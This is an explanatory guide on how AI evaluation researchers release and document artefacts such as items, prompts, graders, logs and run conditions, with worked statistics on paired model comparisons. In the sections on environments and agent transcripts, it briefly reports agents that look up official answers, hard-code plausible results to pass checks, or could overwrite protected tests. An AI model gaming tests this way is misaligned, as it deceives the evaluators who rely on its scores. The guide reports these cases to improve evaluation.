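# Releasing and reporting artefacts in AI evaluation research

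## What it means to reproduce an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does something, or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations of language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) work like an exam. Researchers give the model a set of questions or tasks, mark its answers and report a score. A set of tasks that many people reuse is called a benchmark. Whether a reader can check a score depends on which artefacts the researchers release. Artefacts are anything beyond the paper's text that a reader needs to check or reuse the work, such as the questions, the software and the model's answers.

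Conventions for reproducing AI evaluations are still new. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

### From a question to a claim

An invented benchmark has 200 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and one item is "Which of these four compounds boils at the highest temperature?" A data file stores the item with an identifier, its four options and the correct letter, B. The harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It puts the question into a prompt template that includes the instruction "Answer with a single letter". The example so far has two artefacts, the item file and the prompt template.

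The harness then sends the prompt to a model under particular settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and reasoning effort controls how much work it does before it answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to document both. It also asks them to name the company serving the model, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Answers vary somewhat even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. This step should produce a configuration record of the model version, provider, date and settings.

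The model's reply, such as "B, because its hydrogen bonding is strongest," is the raw output. A grader (the rule, program, person or language model that marks an answer right or wrong) then finds the correct letter and scores the item 1. For open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model with a written marking scheme. In that case, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators also keep the grader's logs and compare a sample of its marks with human marks. If each question is run five times, someone must also decide whether to require one right answer, require a majority or take the mean, since each choice measures something different.

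The marks for all 200 items form a table of item-level scores, and an analysis script turns the table into an aggregate score, here 150 right, or 75%. The paper's claim might then be that this model, X, is better at chemistry than model Y, which got 146 right, or 73%.

A release can follow these steps closely. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of language models as graders, lists its artefacts folder by folder: items with stable identifiers, prompt templates and their paraphrases, raw outputs (including those the software failed to parse), model identifiers and call dates, human labels, analysis scripts, and the source tables behind the figures. A run log, which records one evaluation run item by item, holds much of this in one place.

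### Recounting, rerunning and rebuilding

Someone who doubts the 75% could mark the recorded answers again and count the correct ones. A result is verifiable if the reported numbers follow from the recorded outputs, which can be checked without querying the model again. It is reproducible if another team gets the same result by rerunning the whole test with the original artefacts, including the items, prompts and harness. It is replicable if another team reaches the same finding with its own implementation or data, for example with a different set of 200 chemistry questions.

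A result can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the provider updates model X a month after the test. A rerun with identical artefacts now gives 141 right answers, but a recount of the saved outputs still gives 150, so the result is verifiable but no longer reproducible. Or suppose a bug in the grader makes it accept any reply that mentions the correct letter, including "either A or B". A recount with the original grader gives 150 and a rerun gives about 150, but a team that writes its own, stricter grader may find that Y scores higher.

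The finding could also fail to replicate without any bug. The standard error of a 75% score on 200 questions is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, and X leads Y by only 2, so a fresh set of questions could easily reverse the order. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured this kind of fragility in an evaluation of his own, which ranked eight open models by how consistently they inferred the structure of a prompt. Because he had saved 293 raw outputs, he could redraw the set of prompts at random many times and recompute the ranking each time. The ranking could identify the worst model but could not reliably identify the best. The two worst models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the redraws, the top two in only 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%.

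Verifiability is the least familiar of these terms. In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose that reviewers check experiment logs against the paper and recompute its metrics from results files. They concede that authors can forge such files. Recomputing the metrics catches errors in calculating or reporting a number, but is much weaker against deliberate deception.

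The other two words have been used inconsistently, as Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) describes. In the early 1990s, the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data and getting the same results, a job so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". Replicating meant writing new software from the published description. In laboratory science, however, reproducibility had long meant agreement between different laboratories with different equipment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose artefacts pass a review, adopted the laboratory usage in 2016. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that it had swapped the two definitions after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019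 therefore means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge today.

Two other usages are common enough to include in the comparison. In 2016, Steven Goodman and colleagues tried to avoid the confusion by using longer labels. Drummond (2009) used the words in the old ACM sense in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, whose argument is discussed below.

| Who | Another team reruns the authors' artefacts | Another team gets the finding its own way |
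| --- | --- | --- |
| Claerbout | reproducibility | replicability |
| Drummond, 2009 | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | reproducibility |
| Goodman and colleagues, 2016 | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproducibility | replicability |

Machine-learning researchers use these words even more broadly. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) sorted 101 papers on the subject by their main concern. Only 16.8% were mainly about another team rerunning the original code and data, while 19.8% were about how to tell which of several models is better. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a paper is reproducible unless the paper defines the term.

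### When the test is the product

Most machine-learning papers propose a method, such as a new way of training a model, and use a benchmark to show that it works. In an evaluation paper, the evaluation itself is the contribution. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, acknowledged this difference in 2026 when it renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and said that submissions need not introduce a new model or beat a baseline.

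A bug in a benchmark's grader therefore affects every score that anyone later obtains with it, whereas a bug in the code for one method affects only that method's results. People do build on each other's tests, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to start by surveying existing public benchmarks and to inspect the items by hand where they can. This is possible only if someone has released the items.

Whether an evaluation can be reproduced also depends on who owns the model. The log checks that Hicsonmez and colleagues propose include learning curves, which only the people who trained a model can supply. Evaluators often have no such access and instead query a commercial model that its owner can change at any time. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of scientific papers, was released with its code, configuration files, prompts and model outputs, but its reproducibility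 statement still includes a warning that provider updates may shift the exact numbers. If the provider withdraws the model, the result cannot be reproduced, whatever the evaluators have released. The saved outputs are then the only direct evidence of what the model did, so verifiability matters more for these evaluations than for work where researchers own everything they test.

### The stages of a conference paper

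Much AI research appears at conferences, where the duty to release artefacts is tied to particular dates in the review and publication process. The 2026 calendar in NeurIPS's *Dates and Deadlines* is a representative example. Authors submitted the full paper by 6 May. They received reviews from other researchers on 22 July, and a week of discussion with these reviewers began on 27 July. Decisions followed on 24 September. If a paper was accepted, its authors had until 6 November, the camera-ready deadline, to submit the final version for the proceedings, the conference's published collection of papers.

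Review is usually double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. This complicates release, since a link to a laboratory's own website reveals where the paper came from. Authors have to refer to their earlier work in the third person, as the NeurIPS formatting instructions require, and put code and data somewhere that does not reveal their names. The Evaluations & Datasets Track made double-blind review its default in 2026, with an exception for datasets that authors cannot fully anonymise.

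Sharing with reviewers is thus separate from sharing with the public. In that track, NeurIPS asks for datasets to be open to reviewers at submission, and for all code and data for an accepted paper to be public by the camera-ready deadline. Other conferences ask for less. AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference, made the link to code and data optional at the camera-ready stage in 2026. At NeurIPS, six months passed between submission and the final version, long enough for a provider to change the tested model before the public could try to rerun the evaluation.

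### How much authors should release

The most demanding view is that authors should publish everything that produced their results. A 2010 round-table at Yale on data and code sharing, with 21 participants from fields ranging from law to geoscience, took roughly this position. In 2007, sixteen machine-learning researchers wrote that reproducibility in their field would be easy if people shared their full code.

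Hicsonmez and colleagues agree that open code, data and trained models offer the most reliable check, but they think privacy, licences and commercial interests will keep preventing their release. They therefore ask for the logs and result files behind each of a paper's claims, so that readers can test them. The burden on reviewers looks manageable, though the evidence is thin. Five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes on average to check metrics with a short script, and 45 minutes to an hour with a long one.

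Chris Drummond, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, doubts that compulsory release does much for science. He argues that an experiment matters because it supports an idea, and that a second experiment adds more support the more it differs from the first. His example is the speed of light. In the seventeenth century Rømer inferred from the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io that light takes time to travel, but many astronomers preferred other explanations. Most of them were persuaded more than fifty years later by Bradley's work on the apparent movement of stars, which had almost nothing in common with Rømer's except the conclusion. Repeating Rømer's observations exactly would not have ruled out the other explanations. Rerunning somebody's code is the extreme case of exact repetition, and he thinks it is mostly a way of policing fraud.

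Drummond (2017), in *Reproducible research*, also worries that nobody will use most of the code that authors submit, and that reviewers who must run it will have less time to think about the paper and so will fall back on narrow technical criteria. He objects to requiring authors to submit code, but not to open data or open-source software, which he thinks people can justify on other grounds.

Soeren Sonnenburg, lead author on the sixteen-author paper, answered him in a 2009 forum exchange that he often had a hard time reproducing published results at all, and would be happy with just that. The statistician Roger Peng replied more fully to an early version of the later article. In *Reproducible Research*, Peng (2012) more or less accepts all the objections but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that modern data analyses are too complex and costly for anyone to repeat in full very often,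 so readers need the materials to question them. He also grants that a determined fraudster can make a fraud reproducible, and does not base his case on catching fraud.

A successful rerun may prove little, as Drummond says, but Plesser seems to have the best answer to this. When a rerun fails, people can use the preserved software, scripts and data to find out why.

Drummond's central point holds for evaluations, since rerunning the chemistry benchmark would never expose its faulty grader. But his prediction that submitted code will go unused does not fit benchmarks well, because researchers publish them for others to run. He prefers experiments that differ more from the original, but these also depend on artefacts. A team testing whether model X still leads under another prompt needs the original questions and prompt, or it cannot tell which difference changed the score.

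## Choosing what an evaluation paper should release

Authors seldom have time to tidy and publish everything a project produces, and some artefacts help readers far more than others. Authors can choose what to release by listing the paper's claims and, beside each one, the artefacts a sceptical reader would need to check it.

A hypothetical paper tests models A and B on 400 legal questions. A answers 248 correctly (62%) and B answers 228 correctly (57%). A language model grades the answers, and some lawyers answer a subset of the questions for comparison.

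| Claim in the paper | What a reader needs to check it |
| --- | --- |
| A scored 62% and B 57% | each model's answer and mark on every item |
| A is better than B at questions like these | the same marks under shared item identifiers, and the analysis script |
| The answer key is right | items, key, annotation guidelines, each annotator's labels |
| The grader marks as a lawyer would | grader prompt, model answers, and both the grader's and the lawyers' marks on them |
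| Lawyers do better than both models | the lawyers' answers item by item, their instructions and time limit |
| Others can test a new model in the same way | items, prompts, harness and grader |

Making the list before the run helps, because authors can release only the outputs that the software saved. The list also helps them find claims they will be unable to support. If the lawyers never agreed to have their answers published, the authors can ask for permission or give the comparison less emphasis.

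The claims should be specific, since a small change in a claim can change what a reader needs to check it. For example, in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models propose research ideas and then looked for later papers that matched them. For each idea, software retrieved ten papers and a judge model scored how closely each one fitted. A reader who wants to recount the matches needs only the final decisions. But the study also claims that one model's lead over another survives a stricter definition of a match (it shrinks from 19 points to 16). To check that, a reader needs the scores for all ten papers, because the paper that counted as a match under the original definition might fail the stricter one while another passes.

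### Questions, labels and prompts

Readers need the test items and their labels, as well as the scores, to judge whether a test measures what its authors say it does. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. One of them, τ-bench, tests customer service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The correct response is to leave the booking database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, which is higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024.

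Publishing test items takes little work, but copyright may forbid it. Developers may also later train models on the items, so some authors keep part of a test private. The item file should also record which questions belong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points for one model's score, while allowing for the shared passages gives 1.34 points. Readers need to know which passage each question came from to make this correction.

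Annotation guidelines are the instructions given to the people who wrote or checked the labels. Releasing them with each annotator's labels lets readers check how far the answer key rests on agreement between annotators. Most datasets publish only one final label per item, which hides any disagreement. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, eight annotators judged whether ideas matched papers. Their agreement on the core set of pairs was 0.135 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A score this low might mean that the guidelines were vague or that the cases were ambiguous, and readers need the guidelines to tell which. The main concern in releasing individual labels is privacy, so authors should replace annotators' names with codes and ask for their consent at the start.

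Prompts are text files and are easy to publish. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the wording of the question. A template may not be enough, because the benchmark, the software around the model and the provider can each add instructions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found conflicting instructions in AssistantBench, a test of web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent could not find the answer, while the surrounding software's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. Authors can guard against this by publishing a few complete prompts exactly as the model received them, as well as the template.

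### Harness, environment and grader

The harness lets others test a new model in the same way. To test an agent, they also need the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a language model into an agent). Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that scaffolds made a large difference. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, a scaffold built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. A paper that names only the model therefore omits much of what it tested.

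Scaffolds can contain serious errors too. The official τ-bench repository included an agent whose prompt used actual benchmark tasks as worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and threw the results away. Releasing a harness or scaffold is more work than releasing data, since authors have to remove passwords, list the other software it depends on and write instructions. But if they don't release it, every user has to do the work again. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week.

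An environment image is a frozen copy of the operating system, programs and files an agent works with. It lets readers check that the tasks have not changed. OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, relied on live websites for some tasks. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered the measured success of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

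Readers can also search an image for shortcuts. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. An agent could overwrite the tests without knowing the password and score 100% without solving any task. Images can be many gigabytes in size and may contain programs the authors have no right to redistribute. A script that rebuilds the environment from exact software versions is a fair substitute as long as those versions remain available. Zhu and colleagues also recommend supplying an automatic solver to show that someone with the right skills can complete each task.

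Releasing the grader's code, or its prompt if the grader is a language model, lets readers check that correct answers were marked correct. The grading rule can change a score substantially. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) regraded one model's answers to a set of school mathematics problems, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The increase may be unusually large, since this was one model on one test, but readers would need both rules to explain it.

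Some errors are harder to see. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark tests each program on random numbers. It always arranged the numbers in the same shape and memory layout, so programs passed even if they would fail on other layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points.

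A grader is usually a small file. The main argument against publishing it is that developers could tune their models to its weaknesses, which is a real danger if the grader has loopholes. But keeping it secret also prevents honest readers from finding the loopholes, and agents have sometimes found them anyway.

The grader's logs, which NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep, can prevent mistaken conclusions. In the forecasting study, a system succeeded in 54.5% of cases under the main judge but only 29.6% under a second one. Part of this gap came from a software failure. Li and colleagues found that the second judge had returned no usable score in 72 of the 624 cases. Without a list of errors, a reader would probably have attributed the whole gap to the judge's standards.

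### Outputs item by item

A file of item-level outputs should give, for every item and model, the identifier, the raw answer, the text that the grader saw and the mark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing outputs and evaluation code so that others can reproduce the findings, mark the answers by other criteria or run their own statistics. It does not distinguish the raw answer from the text that the grader saw, but the difference can matter. In the forecasting study, a converter between one system and the judge left the key-term field empty in all 3,120 forecasts and cut long explanations short. The converter may have caused some of that system's poor results, and only the raw answers could show whether it did.

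Item-level marks can also change the answer to a paper's main question. In the invented legal test, A leads B by 20 questions out of 400, or 5 percentage points. A reader who has only the totals must treat the two scores as independent. Miller gives the standard error of the gap in that case as

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For scores that are simply right or wrong, SE² for each model is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share right and n the number of items. So

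SE(unpaired) = √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.57 × 0.43/400) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.4. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, so this one could easily be luck.

Suppose the authors also publish the marks for each item, and a reader sorts the 400 questions like this.

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
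| A right | 212 | 36 |
| A wrong | 16 | 136 |

The models agree on 348 questions, and these reveal nothing about which is better. The whole comparison depends on the other 52, of which A wins 36 and B wins 16. To use this information, take the difference dᵢ between the two marks on each item i, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. With d̄ as the average difference, the paired formula is

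SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

If b is the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, this is very nearly

SE(paired) ≈ √( ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n ) = √( (52/400 − (20/400)²) / 400 ) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. Now z ≈ 2.8, and the gap is unlikely to be luck. The models, questions and answers are the same as before. The error has roughly halved because the two models tend to find the same questions hard, and pairing removes the part of the noise that comes from which hard questions happen to be in the test.

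A reader cannot tell from the totals alone how much pairing would help. The paired error would be about 1.1 points if A had been right on every question that B got right, but about 4.5, worse than the unpaired figure, if the two models' correct answers had overlapped as little as the totals allow. Authors who cannot publish item-level marks can at least report the correlation between the two models' marks (about 0.73 here), from which a reader can work out the paired error, though the reader then has to take the correlation on trust. Miller encourages authors to report the correlation whether or not they publish the marks.

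Readers can run these calculations without programming them by using *evalci* (2026), a free Python library that compares models from a table of items using decades-old statistics. If each model answered each question several times, the table should contain every attempt. Averaging the attempts before pairing can make much smaller differences detectable, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which measured the noise in comparisons between many pairs of models.

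Authors still often omit item-level outputs. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original, performs as well as the original. None came with item-level outputs for the tasks it relied on, though three came with outputs for other tasks. He does not claim that 16 sources represent the field, but pairing results item by item matters a great deal for claims like these. In a separate collection of 1,707 public comparisons, mostly between compressed models and their originals, 145 showed the same accuracy for both models, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. For a test of a few thousand items, the missing file would take up a few megabytes, so file size seems a poor reason to omit it.

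### Agent transcripts

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and the final score shows none of them. A transcript records the instructions, the model's messages, its tool use, the results and any errors. Readers can use it to check whether the agent succeeded in the way the authors intended, and whether it failed because it lacked the skill or for some other reason.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is the fullest public example. Kapoor and colleagues published every log from 21,730 runs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is too much for people to read, so for several of the benchmarks they used a language model to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, they identified eight cases in which an agent found the official answer online, for instance in the published dataset.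 In other tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to get past the checks. Some failures were also much worse than others that received the same score. For example, a web agent scores zero whether it gives up or leaks a customer's credit card number.

Transcripts can also reveal that a score is too low. In about 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Obstacles did not cause all of those failures, since agents met them in successful runs too. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases where the cause is clear in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their own study of τ-bench's airline tasks, errors and ambiguities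 in the tasks had nearly halved the measured rate at which agents succeed five times in a row.

They argue that better benchmarks cannot replace transcripts, because designers will not foresee every trick a capable agent might find. The argument is persuasive for agents but weak for a multiple-choice test, where the answer and the mark are nearly the whole record. They also accept that the tools for reading logs make mistakes, which is a further reason to publish the logs themselves, so that other teams can search them with different tools.

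Releasing logs takes a moderate amount of money and work. At about four characters per token, the leaderboard's logs would take up about 10 gigabytes of text, which is cheap to store compared with the roughly $40,000 spent on the runs. Authors have to inspect transcripts before release because they can contain personal data, test answers or dangerous instructions. Several well-known leaderboards, including those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to publish logs alongside their scores.

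### Analysis scripts and human baselines

The analysis script shows which items the authors excluded, how they treated missing answers and how they calculated the error bars. Without it, a reader who recounts the marks and gets 61% instead of 62% cannot tell whether the difference comes from an error or an undocumented choice. The script already exists, so releasing it usually takes an hour or two of cleaning and one test on another computer.

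Human baseline data support claims that a model does better or worse than people, but an average alone is hard to interpret. In the invented legal test, suppose the lawyers answered only 100 of the 400 questions and got 70% right. They seem to be ahead of model A, which scored 62% overall. But if those 100 questions were easier than the rest, A may have scored 74% on them. Readers can check this only if they have the answers to individual questions. They also need to know who the lawyers were, what they were paid, how long they had and whether they could look things up. The main drawback of releasing these data is the risk to privacy, which is easiest to deal with before the test, by asking participants to agree to the release of their answers without their names.

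### What different kinds of paper need

A new benchmark needs the most complete release, because its authors are inviting other people to use it. They need to publish at least the items or a way to run them, the prompts, harness, grader and environment, and the outputs behind the first published scores. *BetterBench* (2024) measured how far benchmarks fall short. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and other users, then drew up 46 criteria and scored 24 benchmarks on each, from 0 to 15. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers code and data. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and four more had a script for only some results.

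A high score in such a review does not make a benchmark valid. Reuel and colleagues weighted every criterion equally and did not try to judge whether a test measures what it claims to. Zhu and colleagues' checklist comes closer to assessing validity, because they ran experiments to confirm the faults it suggested. Seven of their ten benchmarks had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could give the wrong mark, and eight were published without acknowledging weaknesses in their design. Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, and reduced its overestimate of agents' success by 33 points. Authors can use *BetterBench* to find missing files, then use the checklist to find errors in the files they have.

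An audit of an existing benchmark usually needs no new items. It should state exactly which version it examined, list the faulty items by identifier, give the reason for each decision and report the scores before and after correction. It should also include copies of the material, since the original may change. Singh released an archived copy and a digital fingerprint of every source in his audit, so readers can check his classifications against what he saw. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), a statistical study of which models fail which questions, used other people's records, and missing details about versions and collection limited how far it could reconstruct the original tests. Its own processed tables and analysis code are not public either, so the next team will lack these as well as the original details.

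For a new metric, or way of turning answers into a score, the most useful artefacts are the metric's code and the outputs its authors tested it on. Readers can then compute the old and new scores from the same answers and see which models change rank. A few small cases with known results also help people who rewrite the metric in another programming language. Authors who ran no models themselves need not publish a harness.

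A paper about a software tool makes claims about the tool's behaviour, so the code is the main evidence. The code should come with a version number, a list of dependencies, automatic tests and a short example that a new user can run. For a statistics library such as *evalci*, the most persuasive test would compare its results with textbook calculations. If the paper claims that the tool is faster or more accurate than its rivals, it should also include the data and settings behind that comparison. The 2026 NeurIPS rules similarly require code at submission for reusable tools and benchmarks, but not for every kind of paper.

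Researchers who run a study with human participants, for instance to test whether an AI assistant helps doctors, should release the instructions, questionnaires, recruitment criteria, the rule for assigning people to groups, the reasons for excluding anyone, and the participants' responses with names removed. They should also publish the AI system's replies, because participants may have seen different ones. If detailed responses could identify somebody, the researchers can publish summaries and the analysis script, and let approved researchers see the detailed responses. A small set of made-up responses in the same format lets everyone else at least check that the script runs.

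### Licences, documentation and permanent deposit

A public file is not automatically free to use. If a project on the code-sharing site GitHub has no licence, the site's terms let other users view it and copy it within GitHub, but give them no general right to use it. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, followed the links in papers from the machine-learning conference ICML and found that only about half of the repositories had a licence file, a share that had hardly changed over the years.

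Authors commonly put code under a software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and data under a Creative Commons licence such as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse and adapt the material if they credit the source. Authors can license only what they own, so those who build a benchmark from exam papers or news articles must follow the terms of the originals. If the terms differ, the licence file should list the exceptions item by item.

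Documentation has improved in some respects. Of the repositories in ICML's 2024 papers, 95% had a README, a file that usually explains what a project is and how to run it. Only 39.2% had either of the two standard files for listing dependencies, although about 90% used Python, for which a single command creates such a file. Wolter and Veeramacheneni searched for particular file names and examined the repositories in 2025, so some authors may have recorded this information elsewhere or added it after publication.

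A benchmark's README should also explain what the test measures, where the items came from and what the scores do not show. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 documentation fields and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of them filled in. This probably understates how well authors document their benchmarks, because only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the descriptive fields, and a benchmark without one may still have a well-documented paper. But people who compare benchmarks through such databases will not see that documentation. Machine-readable descriptions help with this, and NeurIPS asks authors of datasets to use a format called Croissant, which Hugging Face and several other hosting sites generate in part automatically.

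Finally, authors have to decide where to store the files. A code-hosting site is convenient for fixing bugs and answering questions, but the owner can change, rename or delete the project, so the link in the paper may later lead to something else or to nothing. An archive such as Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, stores a fixed copy and gives it a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent label that still leads to the record if its web address changes. Depositing files is free for most projects and takes minutes once they are ready.

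Authors can develop the code on GitHub, deposit a copy in an archive when they finish the paper, and cite the DOI of that exact version. For *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of models on engineering problems, the authors plan to release the items, answer keys, every model reply with its grade, and the prompts and replies from their check of the models' reasoning in a public repository under CC BY 4.0, with an archived copy under a DOI. A deposit with a DOI can still be missing files, so it is worth downloading it on a different computer and recalculating one of the paper's numbers from it. If authors later correct a faulty item, they should deposit the new set as a separate version and leave the old one in place, because the scores in the paper were calculated from the old one.

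## Recording run conditions that may change

An archive preserves the authors' own files, but the model, the servers it runs on and the websites an agent visits usually belong to other people, who can change them at any time. Another team may therefore run the released code unchanged and get a different score or an error. Authors cannot prevent this, but they can record the conditions of each run as it happens and save the outputs.

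### Models that change or disappear

Most evaluators reach commercial models through an API, a service that receives prompts over the internet and returns the model's replies. Nobody outside the company can keep a copy of such a model, as a programmer can with an old version of a software library. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of applications built on these services, points out that every request fails after the shutdown date. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026 with 60 to 114 days' notice, which is shorter than the six months between submission and final version at NeurIPS. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models.

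Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how much published work this affects. They looked up retirement dates for the 50 models that biomedical abstracts named most often between 2022 and early 2026. In 42% of 8,931 mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The share was 54% for models available only through commercial APIs. The overall figure is lower because it includes models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its replies), and nobody can withdraw those. The true shares may be higher, because they counted GPT-4o, the second most common model, as safe because it had no retirement date when they collected the data.

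Using an open model through someone else's service only partly protects against changes in run conditions. All eight models in Sarkar's evaluation were open, but he queried them through a commercial host, which withdrew four within ten weeks. Other teams could still run the public weights on their own machines, but their hardware and software would differ from his.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Wolfrath and colleagues mention silent updates to the weights, redirected requests and undisclosed further training that changes the model's behaviour. They want journals to require the full version string, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because "GPT-4o" may refer to different models in different months. Authors should record this dated identifier, the provider and the time of every request. For an open model, they can record the revision hash, a code that identifies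 the exact version of the weights, and archive the weights if the licence allows it.

Once a model is no longer available, researchers have only its saved outputs, which can't show how it would have answered a different prompt. Authors who expect questions about their choice of prompt should try a few alternatives while they still have access to the model. Including one open model in the evaluation also helps, even if it is not the main interest. If a later team reproduces the original score for the open model but not for the commercial one, the harness is probably working and the commercial model has probably changed.

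### Variation at temperature zero

A temperature of zero and a fixed random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices) do not guarantee that a model will give the same reply to the same prompt. At temperature zero the model always chooses the token it rates as most probable, but the probabilities themselves can vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measures that variation, reports that researchers commonly assume the two settings are enough for reproducible results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". It also describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies.

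Rounding, the usual explanation for why replies to the same prompt vary, is only part of the cause. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), but the same additions in the same order always give the same total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains what changes the order, a cause that Thinking Machines Lab identified. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch can affect the order in which the chip does its additions. A prompt sent at a busy moment can therefore get slightly different token probabilities from the same prompt sent at a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

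*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test fluctuated by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Researchers can eliminate this variation with software that does the additions in the same order regardless of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies this way. The software slows the server, by about 33% according to *GYROval* and by 61.5% for an early version according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Commercial APIs don't currently guarantee identical replies, so the software is mainly an option for people who run open models themselves. They should record the type and number of chips, the numerical precision, the batch size and the version of the serving software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models in 12 runtime configurations because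 researchers often overlook such details, which may depend on what hardware is available that day.

Temperature zero can also make estimates noisier, a point *GYROval* takes from Miller's work on error bars. On a true/false test where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ordinary sampling over many runs leaves a variance of 1/12 per question. At temperature zero the model gets almost every question either always right or always wrong, so the variance rises to 1/4, and repeating the test cannot reduce it. Several runs at the model's normal temperature will often give a better estimate than one run at zero.

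Authors should record the number of runs and the score of each, as well as the settings. Some tools vary the number of runs by item. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released one such tool, optstop, with *Optimal stopping* (2026). It keeps running items whose results are uncertain and stops when the results are precise or stable enough. When a tool like this is used, readers need the number of runs for each item and the stopping rule.

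### Failures, retries and repeated campaigns

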